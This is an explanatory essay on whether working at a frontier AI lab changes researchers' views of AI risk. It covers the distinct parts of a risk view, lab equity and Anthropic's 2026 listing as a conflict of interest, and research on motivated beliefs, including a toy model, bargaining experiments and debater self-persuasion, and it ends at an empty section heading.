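# Whether working at a frontier AI lab changes researchers' views of AI risk

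## What does it mean for a researcher's view of AI risk to drift?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Many researchers think more powerful versions of these models could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. They most often discuss the danger of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The labs' leaders share the worry to some degree. In May 2023 the heads of all three companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

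Some people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe go to work for the companies that may cause it. A risk-aware researcher is someone who held this view before joining a lab. One example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote at length about such risks before moving to Anthropic. Critics and some lab employees say that pay, company shares, colleagues and daily work on the product make these researchers less concerned, or lead them to soften what they say about the risks.

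Belief drift is a gradual change in a person's views after joining a lab, whatever its cause. The term does not imply that the change is a mistake. It applies whether a researcher grows less worried because the evidence has improved or because being worried now has personal downsides.

### Why people who fear AI work at the labs

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, sets out the case for and against. Some lab jobs directly address the danger, including research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), security against the theft of models, and company rules on when a model is safe to release. People in these jobs have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed collaborators than they would elsewhere. A careful lab may also lead its rivals to take more care. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's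 2023 "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety conditions the company placed on its own progress, seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar documents. Lab experience can also be useful after someone leaves. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points out that many people respect the opinions of former lab staff, one of whom has testified before a US Senate committee.

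Another reason to join a lab is the hope of making it more careful. 80,000 Hours calls this a bonus and advises against making it a main reason to join. But one of the eleven unnamed experts whose answers Hilton (2023) compiled for 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* wrote that much of the benefit of safety researchers comes from their influence on the norms of the organisations around them, more than from their research.

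If that is right, belief drift matters a good deal, because someone who joins a lab to raise concerns about AI risk is of little use in that role once they stop worrying. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post that advises against every lab job, lists what it would take to steer a lab from inside. The newcomer must gain influence, avoid adopting the lab's outlook, push the organisation against its economic incentives, and survive the backlash long enough to make a difference. Of these conditions, people find it easiest to assume that they will avoid adopting the lab's outlook.

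Other reasons for joining depend less on staying concerned about AI risk, but they still depend on it somewhat. Someone who joined for the computing power can run good experiments while feeling calm about the future, but which experiments that person thinks are worth running also depends on how concerned they are. In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, Bailey weighed up a safety job at Google DeepMind. One way Bailey thought the move could do harm was by leading to a false belief that alignment is not so hard, and then to a gradual shift into work that makes models more powerful or mainly protects the company's reputation.

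### Four things that can change

People who say that a colleague has "gone soft on risk" may mean any of four things:

- The estimated probability of catastrophe, which is how likely the person thinks it is that advanced AI will end in disaster.
- The judgement that one's own lab makes the world safer, which compares the world as it is with a world in which the lab did not exist.
- The amount of risk one will accept, whether in releasing a model or in staying at a company that releases it.
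- The public stance, meaning what a person says or signs in public, which may differ from what they believe.

The parts of a researcher's view can change separately, as the hypothetical case of a researcher named Mara shows. When she joins a lab, she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent and thinks the lab does slightly more good than harm. She has told her friends that she will resign if the lab ever releases a model before finishing the safety tests, and she gives her 20 per cent figure to anyone who asks, including journalists.

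During her first year, the press office asks staff to clear interviews in advance, and Mara stops giving them. This changes her public stance but not her beliefs. In her second year, a rival is about to launch, and the lab releases a model with two tests unfinished. She dislikes the decision but stays. In private she still puts the probability at 20 per cent, and she still thinks the lab does slightly more good than harm, but she now accepts a risk that she once expected to resign over. In her third year, she gets to know people at the rival company, finds their precautions worse than she had imagined, and concludes that her own lab's existence matters enormously. Surveys of her probability estimate on her first day and three years later would show no change.

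Her estimate could also have changed while every other view she arrived with stayed the same. Suppose new methods for reading the inner workings of models persuade her that engineers will probably catch a misaligned system in time, and her estimate falls to 10 per cent. She might still quit over the two unfinished tests.

These distinctions matter in real disputes. Nate Soares, a critic of the labs who posts as So8res, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that lab leaders regularly acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and justify going on by saying that they can race more safely than the competition. In Soares's account, the leaders still consider the risk high, but continue because of a judgement about their own lab. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes that same kind of judgement becoming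 less favourable. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit in the late summer of 2026, partly after losing confidence that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence.

The four are separable, but they depend on one another. Bailey notes that the harder you think alignment is, the less value you should place on working at a lab. Someone who already works at a lab and wants to keep thinking well of the job has a motive to reason backwards, from the job being worthwhile to alignment being easier.

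### Suggested causes and rival explanations

Critics suspect that money, colleagues and daily work can each cause drift. Labs pay well and usually add shares or rights to shares in the company, so a researcher who decides that the lab is dangerous may also be deciding to give up a large sum. This might lead to motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one would like to be true, usually without noticing. Colleagues may matter because people tend to conform to those around them and hear mostly the arguments that their friends find interesting. Daily work may matter because someone who spends years getting a system to function comes to associate it with bugs and deadlines, and has reason to hope that time was well spent.

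Three other processes can look much like drift. Learning is a change of view that follows from new evidence and would be justified even for someone with no personal stake. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that colleagues may change a newcomer's mind with good arguments, and that close contact with AI systems makes both their power and their weaknesses easier to understand. Selection changes a group's average view through who joins and who leaves. If half of a lab's staff put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent and the other half at 10, the average is 20. If the more worried half resigns, the average drops to 10, though nobody has changed their mind. Silence means that staff are still concerned but stop saying so. Until May 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticising the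 company or acknowledging that the agreements existed.

The explanations can also mix, which is part of why a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate them. A newcomer who owns no shares and listens only to good arguments is still learning from a filtered sample if the colleagues who supply those arguments own shares and have unconsciously dropped the ones that made them uncomfortable. Social pull also exists outside labs. Zarkesh reports that much of the shift in perspective came after leaving Anthropic, over three months and hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. Distance from Anthropic may have made its faults easier to see, or the new circle may have had its own effect, and Zarkesh's account fits both.

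### Company policy and staff belief

A change in a lab's strategy is poor evidence about the beliefs of any given employee, though critics often cite such changes as proof that the lab's people have changed. Zarkesh describes a large change at Anthropic, which was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research (work that makes models more powerful) at all. By this account, the company then adopted a strategy of staying near the frontier without accelerating it, and over time came to regard pushing forward as desirable.

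A few executives can change a policy while most of the staff disagree, and new investors or a faster rival can force a change that nobody inside wanted. The staff who carry it out may be following instructions without having changed their own views. Ellen (2024) makes this point about competitive pressure in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, arguing that once DeepMind had merged with Google Brain, OpenAI had partnered with Microsoft, and Anthropic had pitched investors a model ten times more capable, managers could direct researchers to work they had never signed up for, and the researchers could comply or lose their jobs.

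Zarkesh describes another way a lab can come to accept more risk, even if its leaders are as concerned as before and their estimate of the danger hasn't changed. Someone who believes their lab is more likely than its competitors to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. At least one Anthropic team lead became less convinced that the company should advance the frontier during the period when, by this account, it was becoming more committed to doing so.

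### Early statements of the claim

A general version of the idea predates the current labs' prominence. Habryka (2019) argued in *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality* that highly competent people in positions of power often hold less accurate beliefs than much less competent people without power, because powerful people's incentives are not aligned with the truth.

By 2023 people were applying the idea directly to AI companies, including two of the eleven experts in the *Anonymous advice* collection. One had noticed that people at labs tend to "have or develop" the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that motivated reasoning and social conformity explained a significant part of this. Only the people who develop the view at a lab have drifted, since those who already have it when they arrive reflect selection. The same expert still recommended lab jobs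 to many people early in their careers, and suggested that alignment researchers divide their time between labs and other places.

The other expert would not be surprised to hear of someone who goes to OpenAI or DeepMind to build skills, makes friends among AI researchers, comes to appreciate the systems, and ends up agreeing that people exaggerate the risk, without ever meeting an argument for this "that they would endorse from their starting point". That last condition is a usable way to distinguish bad drift from learning, but it may be too strict, because some of what a person learns by working with a technology is hard to put into an argument, and a starting point can be wrong. Both remarks are weak evidence. 80,000 Hours approached 22 people, half of them replied, and these two offered an impression and a hypothetical story.

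80,000 Hours included a milder form of the warning in its career review. Some of the people it consulted feared that lab staff would change their minds because of the influence of those around them, not for reasons they would endorse. The organisation thought a complete reversal unlikely, because the leading companies are themselves at least somewhat concerned about risk. It added that becoming more like one's colleagues is probably bad if one was right, on arrival, that the company took the risks too lightly, a condition that critics tend to leave out. According to the note introducing the forum edition of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, the organisation revised the article in 2024 because the events of the preceding year had left it more concerned about such jobs.

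Ellen argued more bluntly on a forum in 2024 that working long hours for a profit-making company, among others "paid like you are", makes it harder to keep one's bearings and think clearly about safety. This was one strand of a wider case against safety research at labs, and Ellen supported it with a single anecdote. A safety researcher at a lab had offered to read Ellen's outline on the problem of controlling advanced AI, mentioned being low on energy, and never got back in touch. The anecdote shows that the researcher was tired and had too much to do, but not whether their view of the danger had changed.

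One commenter replied that the mechanism can work in reverse. Because a group's beliefs converge over time, the commenter argued, a lab where some staff keep making a persuasive case that AI could kill everyone will end up more worried than a lab where nobody does. On this view, risk-aware people should take the jobs, perhaps even jobs that advance capabilities, because otherwise someone less concerned will.

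Both sides could be right. Suppose ten colleagues average their opinions completely, and one newcomer puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent while the other nine put it at 5. All ten finish at 6.5 per cent. The newcomer has lost about two-thirds of their concern, but the group is more worried than if the newcomer had also started at 5. Real offices do not average so evenly, because a manager's opinion counts for more than a recruit's and one good argument can persuade a majority. Still, a researcher may drift a long way and have made the lab slightly more careful, which neither Ellen nor the commenter considered.

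Later versions of the claim are stronger. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues, under the heading "You Will Be Assimilated", that pressure to advance the technology can "distort everything lab employees think, do, and say". As Mara's case shows, thinking, doing and saying are separate, so evidence that one has changed is not evidence that the others have.

Bailey's account is more modest and more useful because it describes a real experience. While applying for the Google DeepMind job, Bailey promised to give away any pay beyond what a less lucrative position would offer. The job became less attractive almost immediately, although Bailey lived well below their means, had no offer yet, and had not noticed being drawn to the money before. A commenter offered another explanation, that the promise itself may have made the job unpleasant to think about because giving money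 away feels like a loss. Under either explanation, the job's appeal changed, but Bailey did not report any change in how dangerous AI seemed.

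## What do lab researchers stand to gain or lose?

Part of the pay that Bailey promised to give away would probably have been equity (shares, or rights to shares, in an employer) in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. A researcher who keeps their job earns the same salary whatever the lab decides about safety, but the value of their equity depends on what investors think of the company. A researcher who persuades the lab to delay a model may therefore reduce their own savings. This is a conflict of interest, because the researcher's private gain could bias the judgement their role requires.

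### Salary, shares and the wait to sell

Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that in November 2026 Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for "staff" software engineers, a senior grade. Equity is additional, usually in the form of stock options or stock units. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so an employee with an option at $3 gains $80 when the share trades at $83. A stock unit is a promise of a share.

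Employees come to own their equity gradually, on a schedule called vesting. At technology companies, a quarter commonly vests after one year and the rest in instalments over the next three, so someone who leaves after two years forfeits half. Many companies also grant more equity to people who stay, so a valued researcher nearly always has some unvested equity to lose by leaving.

Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private, because there is no public market for them. Labs therefore arrange occasional sales in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. In October 2025 OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Such a sale can make a researcher less dependent on the company's fortunes, but some Anthropic staff are thought to have spent the proceeds of earlier sales on exercising more of their options,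 partly for tax reasons, which left them with more shares than before.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and raised a record $81.3 billion, Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. The shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17.

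Cameron reports that the company was worth $1.27 trillion at that close, while *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports about $1.76 trillion. The two probably count different numbers of shares, since the lower figure implies about 13 billion and the higher about 18 billion. Anthropic had roughly 13.4 billion shares outstanding, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and staff and others had rights to acquire billions more.

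Anthropic's shares soon fell below their offer price, closing at $81.91 on 24 November (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). They touched $73.85 that week before reaching a record close of $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*). By 3 December they were back near $83, and the next day they rose 11 per cent to $91.88 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*).

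Anthropic's staff own a large part of the company. Citing its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Cameron reports that employees held around 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average fixed price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other equity awards. At $83 a share, the options would bring a gain of about $144 billion and the other awards would be worth about $91 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) gives a similar total of $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees.

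Most employees have much less than that average. Cameron cites Hill.com estimates that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and 600 early employees have more than $100 million, which would leave nearly half the workforce with less than $10 million. The filing totals also do not show how much of the equity has vested or how much staff would lose by leaving.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes another kind of share, Class E, which goes only to employees other than the founders. Class E shares carry votes on certain limited matters but no economic rights, so they add nothing to a researcher's financial stake. The prospectus also describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board and whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic does not ask the same of its safety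 researchers, who can hold equity like other employees.

Most of the new wealth is still hard to spend because of a lock-up, an agreement that bars existing holders from selling for a set time after a listing. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first trading day and can sell another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 earnings, according to Fore. Together with former staff, consultants, officers and non-founder directors, they could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch. A wider group of holders can sell about 1.3 billion more in four batches between 15 December and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion can be sold just after the annual results, and the rest over the following year.

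The dates when researchers can sell their equity could affect safety decisions. A researcher deciding in December whether to support a delay knows roughly when they can next sell, and bad news will cost them more if it breaks the week before that date than the week after.

### What a safety decision could cost

Suppose an Anthropic researcher owns 50,000 vested shares, worth $4.15 million before tax at $83 each. The researcher's team finds worrying behaviour in a new model, and everyone expects the share price to halve if the company cancels the release. Cancelling would then cost the researcher about $2.1 million, or between two and a half and six years of base pay at the salaries Anthropic advertises for staff engineers.

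If the researcher also has 30,000 unvested shares, those are worth $2.49 million at the same price. A researcher who stays and keeps quiet loses no money. Arguing for cancellation and winning would halve the value of all 80,000 shares, a loss of $3.32 million. Arguing, losing and resigning in protest would forfeit only the unvested $2.49 million, unless an exit contract also put the vested shares at risk.

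The conflict also grows with the researcher's influence. If one person's objection raises the chance of cancellation by one percentage point, the expected cost of objecting is about $33,000, which is small beside the salary. If the company has promised to follow that person's recommendation, the full $3.32 million depends on it. Senior safety evaluators and executives therefore face a much sharper conflict than most of their colleagues. The same halving would cost each of Anthropic's seven founders about $10 billion, based on Fore's estimate that each holds a stake of about $19.9 billion.

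Recent recruits with options can be more exposed to a fall in the share price than the size of their holdings suggests. If the price halves from $83, someone with options to buy at $2.91 loses about 52 per cent of the options' value, hardly more than the 50 per cent a shareholder loses. A hypothetical newcomer with options to buy at $60 would go from a gain of $23 a share to nothing.

The assumption that caution lowers the share price will sometimes be wrong. If the model would have caused a disaster that ruined the company, shareholders gain from the cancellation like everyone else. The conflict is strongest when the harm would fall mainly on outsiders or come after the researcher had sold their shares. A halving of the share price is also a severe case, but ordinary trading moves these holdings by similar amounts. Between the low in the week of 24 November and the close on 30 November,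 50,000 shares gained $1.63 million. A researcher who has watched that happen can see how much money a bad headline could cost them.

Anthropic's management appears to worry about employees' financial stake in the company. According to Fore, who cites the news site Axios, it asks job candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had admitted they would not be happy. The question may put off a few people who care only about money, but it is a weak test of how anyone will behave later, because candidates want the job and do not yet own the shares.

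### Why giving the money away does not remove the stake

Some Anthropic staff plan to donate much of their equity, and the company adds to what they give. Staff have described a match of three to one on up to half of an early employee's equity, and one to one on up to a quarter for later employees. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the financial figures Anthropic shared with prospective investors included a non-cash expense for this giving.

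A donor still gains from a higher share price, because the gift grows with it. If an early employee with 50,000 shares pledges 25,000 of them, and the match also comes in shares, charities receive 100,000 shares. These are worth $8.3 million at $83 a share and half that after the cancelled release. The cancellation costs the charities $4.15 million and the employee about $1 million on the shares kept back. Without the pledge, the total loss would have been about $2.1 million. The pledge halves the employee's personal stake, but it makes the total amount the employee cares about, including the charities' shares, two and a half times as sensitive to the price.

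A shareholder who would donate the money to AI safety work has a different incentive from one who wants a bigger house. The donor can ask whether stopping this release would do more good than $4 million of research, a question a selfish shareholder has no reason to consider. But the donor may find it easier to give in to the financial incentive, because keeping the share price up can feel like a duty to the people the money would help.

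The founders' pledges work the same way on a larger scale. Each founder has promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and Fore estimates that together these donations could total over $100 billion. Each would still keep about $4 billion. Refusing the equity would remove the exposure altogether, but it would also eliminate the donation and the match.

### Other labs and other employers

In *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo noted on the day of the listing that Anthropic had gone public before OpenAI. OpenAI's staff therefore still had to wait for the company to arrange a share sale, and could not follow a daily share price.

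Google DeepMind and Meta staff can usually sell their shares soon after they vest, because Alphabet and Meta have been public companies for years. Both companies also earn most of their money from advertising, so a decision about one AI model should affect their share prices less than Anthropic's. If cancelling a model cut Alphabet's share price by 5 per cent, a holding of $4.15 million would lose about $208,000, a tenth of the loss in the Anthropic example.

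A few researchers get offers far larger than these figures. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Jasmine Sun, who writes about the culture of AI companies in San Francisco, also spoke of $100-million packages in an interview with 80,000 Hours, and attributed them to how few people can do the work.

Universities, governments and charities have no shares to offer and pay lower salaries. In 2025 the maximum salary on the US government's General Schedule, which covers most of its white-collar staff, was $195,200, a little over half the minimum in Anthropic's salary range for staff engineers. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Carlsmith left to join Anthropic, paid the fifth-highest-paid employee listed on its public tax filing about $184,000 in 2023, though the filing omits people it employed through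 a separate company. A safety researcher who moves from a lab to one of these employers may give up several hundred thousand dollars a year, not counting equity.

The effect is visible among doctoral students. A friend of Sun's who was doing a computer science PhD at Berkeley told her that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to finish early to take jobs at AI labs, and that some had chosen dissertation topics to suit that plan. This is one student's impression of one cohort, but Sun told 80,000 Hours that she had also seen many independent writers and policy advocates take jobs at the labs.

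### Ties other than equity

A researcher with no shares would still have reasons to avoid trouble at work. A household with a mortgage based on a lab salary may find it hard to live on half as much. Leaving can be even riskier for a foreign researcher on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled workers, who generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country.

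Researchers also stand to gain or lose status. Sun describes "doomer", a word for people who expect AI to end in disaster, as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. She adds that this is truer among investors and start-up founders than in the labs, where many doomers work. The label may therefore matter more to someone thinking of leaving a lab to found or fund a company than to someone who stays.

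Sun also found a fear that makes equity seem worth more than its market price. She interviewed researchers at frontier labs off the record, usually for about an hour, and asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all had no idea. Most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years. Many also believe, she told 80,000 Hours, that anyone who owns no equity in frontier AI will then have no economic power and will be part of what they call the "permanent underclass".

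Sun calls the phrase "permanent underclass" an edgy joke in many ways, and thinks most people who use it do not really believe in one. Her interviewees were friends, acquaintances and strangers whom she approached herself, so they may not be typical. Still, many young workers told her they had sought lab jobs specifically because they were afraid of ending up in the permanent underclass, and people have little reason to invent such an unflattering motive.

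For someone who fears that nobody will pay for their work or their children's, $4.15 million in shares is insurance. People who expect AI to become very powerful soon, including many researchers concerned about its risks, are the most likely to want that insurance. But the shares are useful only if people survive, so a researcher who thinks extinction is likely should value them less. A researcher who is counting on the shares has a reason to hope that AI will take everyone's job without causing extinction.

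## Does a financial stake change what people sincerely believe?

Money is an obvious reason to keep quiet about a danger or to support a release, but it is harder to see why it would change an estimate that nobody else will ever hear. Hoping that AI will turn out safe is different from believing it, and a private belief brings no financial gain. If the researcher with 50,000 Anthropic shares lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 10 per cent and told nobody, the share price would not move, because investors would not know.

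In *Mindful Economics*, a survey of research on motivated beliefs, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) argue that people value beliefs for reasons other than making better choices, and trade away some accuracy to keep them, usually without noticing. They contrast this with the traditional economic account, in which more information can only help because people can use it to choose better or ignore it. The traditional account gives no reason to expect a financial stake to change what people sincerely believe. It implies that a researcher with a fortune in shares has more reason than most to judge the risk accurately, at least to decide when to sell.

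### What a belief is worth to the person who holds it

One reason a financial stake can change sincere beliefs is that optimism is comforting. Someone who expects to be rich and alive in ten years enjoys the prospect now, while someone who expects a disaster lives in dread. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) presents a formal theory in which a person's beliefs balance the pleasure of optimism against the harm from acting on it. The person is unaware of this balancing and cannot infer the true odds from their own beliefs. Their optimism is still limited, so a lottery player may overestimate the chance that their number will come up but cannot believe they will win without a ticket. Shares make the good outcome better, so a shareholder gets more comfort than other people from thinking it likely.

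Another reason is self-image. People like to think of themselves as decent, which is harder for researchers who have chosen to help build a technology they consider dangerous. Lowering their estimate of the danger makes it easier, even if they have given away all their shares. Bénabou and Tirole add that people treat their own past choices as evidence. A researcher who remembers taking the job, but not all the doubts they had at the time, may conclude that they must have had good reasons to think the work was safe enough.

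People may also believe something because it helps them persuade others. Bénabou and Tirole cite a hypothesis by the biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel that humans evolved the capacity to deceive themselves because sincere people are more convincing. A researcher who has to reassure a recruit or a regulator will do it better if they believe the reassurance themselves. This reason solves the puzzle differently from the others, because a private belief improves the researcher's conversations with other people.

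None of this requires anyone to decide to believe something false. People can avoid bad news, as investors do when they check their portfolios mostly on days the market is rising, or hear it and find reasons to discount it. Intelligence may offer little protection. Bénabou and Tirole describe studies in which people who scored highest on tests of numeracy and reflective thinking made fewer self-serving errors on neutral questions but more on politically charged ones, such as climate change and gun control. Later attempts to replicate that result have had mixed success.

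### A toy model

A toy model, much simpler than the ones economists use, makes the trade-off concrete. Let p be the probability of catastrophe that the evidence supports, and q the probability that a person ends up believing. Let s be the comfort the person gains from lower risk, and k the private cost of error. The person settles, without any conscious decision, on the q that maximises

s(1 − q) − (k/2)(q − p)²

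The term s(1 − q) is the comfort, which grows as the believed risk falls. The other term is a penalty for being wrong, which grows with the square of the distance between belief and evidence. The derivative with respect to q is −s − k(q − p), and setting it to zero gives

q = p − s/k

If p = 0.20, s = 0.05 and k = 0.5, then q = 0.10. The person sincerely believes the chance of catastrophe is one in ten, although the evidence supports one in five. These values are invented, and nobody has measured s or k for a lab researcher.

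Some optimism always brings a net benefit in this model because the penalty grows with the square of the error. Moving from 0.20 to 0.19 adds 0.0005 of comfort and a penalty of 0.000025, a twentieth as much. Each further step adds the same comfort but a larger penalty, until at 0.10 another step would add more penalty than comfort. Brunnermeier and Parker find the same pattern in their fuller theory, where a small optimistic bias typically has a noticeable benefit and a much smaller downside.

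Outsiders also want to survive, so their s is above zero too. Someone with no connection to a lab and an s of 0.02 would put the risk at 0.16. If that person and the lab researcher have the same evidence and the same k, the lab's influence is the gap between 0.16 and 0.10, but 0.16 can't be taken as the correct estimate. A researcher who becomes more worried after leaving a lab may just have a smaller bias than before.

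The result also depends heavily on k. If k were 5 instead of 0.5, the researcher would put the risk at 0.19, and the stake would hardly matter. For many dangers k is large. A homeowner who underrates the chance of a fire may not buy a smoke alarm, and may die as a result. But an AI catastrophe would strike everybody, whatever they had believed, and one unworried researcher among thousands has little effect on whether it happens. Bénabou and Tirole discuss the similar case of voting. A single voter almost never decides an election, so a mistaken political opinion is usually said to do its holder very little harm. They caution that this can understate the harm, because political convictions also affect how people see themselves and how others see them. Opinions about AI affect people in the same ways.

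Suppose one researcher's underestimate of AI risk raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million. The researcher's own added risk of death is about that of a 400-kilometre drive, but across eight billion people it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A researcher who felt the full weight of those deaths would have a very large k, and many risk-aware researchers joined a lab because they care about such numbers. Whether this protects them depends on whether concern for strangers keeps unconscious thinking accurate as effectively as concern for oneself does, which the theory does not specify.

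People also suffer less from an error that nobody will expose. Brunnermeier and Parker note that weather forecasters and the people who set published gambling odds make very accurate predictions. Both groups have a professional reason to be right and soon find out whether they were. In *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, Drobner (2022) tested the effect of finding out by giving people feedback about their rank on an intelligence test. Those who expected to learn their true rank straight away interpreted the feedback neutrally, while those who expected never to learn it tended to interpret it flatteringly. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent when it should be 20 may never find out, because decades without a catastrophe would be consistent with either figure.

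Shares can affect k as well as s. A shareholder who is free to sell benefits from an accurate estimate, since holding on too long could lose them money. Someone with unvested or locked-up equity can do little about bad news except worry. Bénabou and Tirole derive the general prediction that the more a person has tied up in an asset they cannot sell, the stronger their incentive to explain away evidence against it.

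### Lawsuits and debates

If a financial stake changes what people believe, people randomly assigned opposite stakes should interpret the same evidence differently. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) tested this with a lawsuit. Pairs of participants received the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each guessed what the judge had awarded, and then the pair had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement before the judge's ruling took effect. The stakes were small. According to the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to the participants, and a guess within $5,000 of the true award earned a $1 bonus.

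Some participants learned their role before they read the file, and others learned it just before bargaining, after they had read the file and guessed the award. Among those who knew their roles from the start, people playing the motorcyclist guessed an award $18,555 higher on average than people playing the driver, and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. Among those who learned their roles late, the gap was $6,936 and 6 per cent of pairs failed to settle. That smaller gap must have been chance, because they guessed before they knew their roles.

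Other versions of the experiment produced gaps of similar size. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, describe a 1993 forerunner with 160 students, who all knew their roles in advance. The gap was $14,527, nearly half of the actual award of $30,560. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same case with 49 pairs of business students, whose bargaining results counted towards a course grade. The gap was $21,783 among pairs who received no special instructions. It was $4,676 among those who first had to list the weaknesses of their own case, too small to distinguish from zero in so few pairs. That suggests the students could see the other side's points but gave them little attention unless asked to.

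The importance of the order is mildly reassuring about risk-aware researchers because, like the participants who read the file first, they formed a view before they had a stake. According to Autor, the hypothesis behind the experiment is that people find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. But researchers keep seeing new evidence after they join a lab. Someone who joined in 2023 has since seen, as an employee, several generations of models and hundreds of papers about them.

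There is also some evidence that people can reverse a judgement after gaining a financial stake in it. Bénabou and Tirole describe a 2010 experiment by Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec in which people predicted a series of binary outcomes, then received a random stake in each outcome and predicted again. People showed a significant tendency to reverse their prediction when they had first predicted the outcome that now paid less, even though the experimenters were paying them for accuracy.

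Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 lawsuit experiment in a computer laboratory and again found that pairs settled less often when they knew their roles before reading the case. The effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data assigned most of the probability to there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication a success, because the effect was in the same direction and participants' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the drop in settlements. A safer conclusion is that the bias probably exists, but that the large gaps found in the 1990s are a poor guide to its size.

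A role can also affect beliefs when no money is involved. In Spamann (2020), *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, 391 law students took part in a mock Supreme Court argument of a real insider-trading case. They were randomly assigned to represent the government, represent the defendant or sit as judges. Afterwards, all predicted anonymously who would win. Half of the government's advocates predicted a government win, compared with 20 per cent of the defendant's advocates and 40 per cent of the judges. Students in most classes had held their roles for 40 minutes or less, but the gap was about the same in the one class that received its roles five days ahead.

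Spamann also reminded some students, before they answered, to give their opinion as neutral observers. The gap was 26 percentage points among advocates who saw the reminder and 31 among all the other advocates who received their roles in class, including those from earlier semesters. That difference could easily be due to chance. But the average may hide a lot of variation between students. Spamann points out that a 30-point gap is consistent with 70 per cent of them having no bias at all. Some people do seem more prone to bias than others. Stark and Milyavsky gave the motorcycle case to 468 law students and found that the role had a larger effect on those who most disliked ambiguity.

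These results fit the toy model only in part. Students with nothing to gain from either verdict should have an s close to zero, unless wanting to be on the winning side counts as comfort. The bias should also shrink when people lose more by being wrong, yet Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment by Engel and Glöckner in which a €100 reward for accurate predictions did not reduce it. Spamann notes that the bias can persist after the role and any motive it provided have ended. That fits another explanation, in which people who build a case for one side come to see the evidence as a whole as supporting that side. If this explanation is right, researchers who had spent years arguing for a lab's strategy would not lose the resulting bias by selling their shares.

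Having to defend a position can shift the beliefs of even skilled debaters, who practise arguing either side of a question. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reports field experiments at international debating competitions, where the organisers assign each team a side at random. Before the debate began, the debaters' factual beliefs and attitudes had already moved towards the side they had to defend, and they had become more confident in its strength. Hearing the opposing arguments did not bring the two sides' views back together. The finding supports the idea that people convince themselves in order to convince others. It also gives more reason to worry about a lab's spokespeople and recruiters than about an engineer who owns just as many shares but seldom has to defend the company.

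### Land, shares and houses

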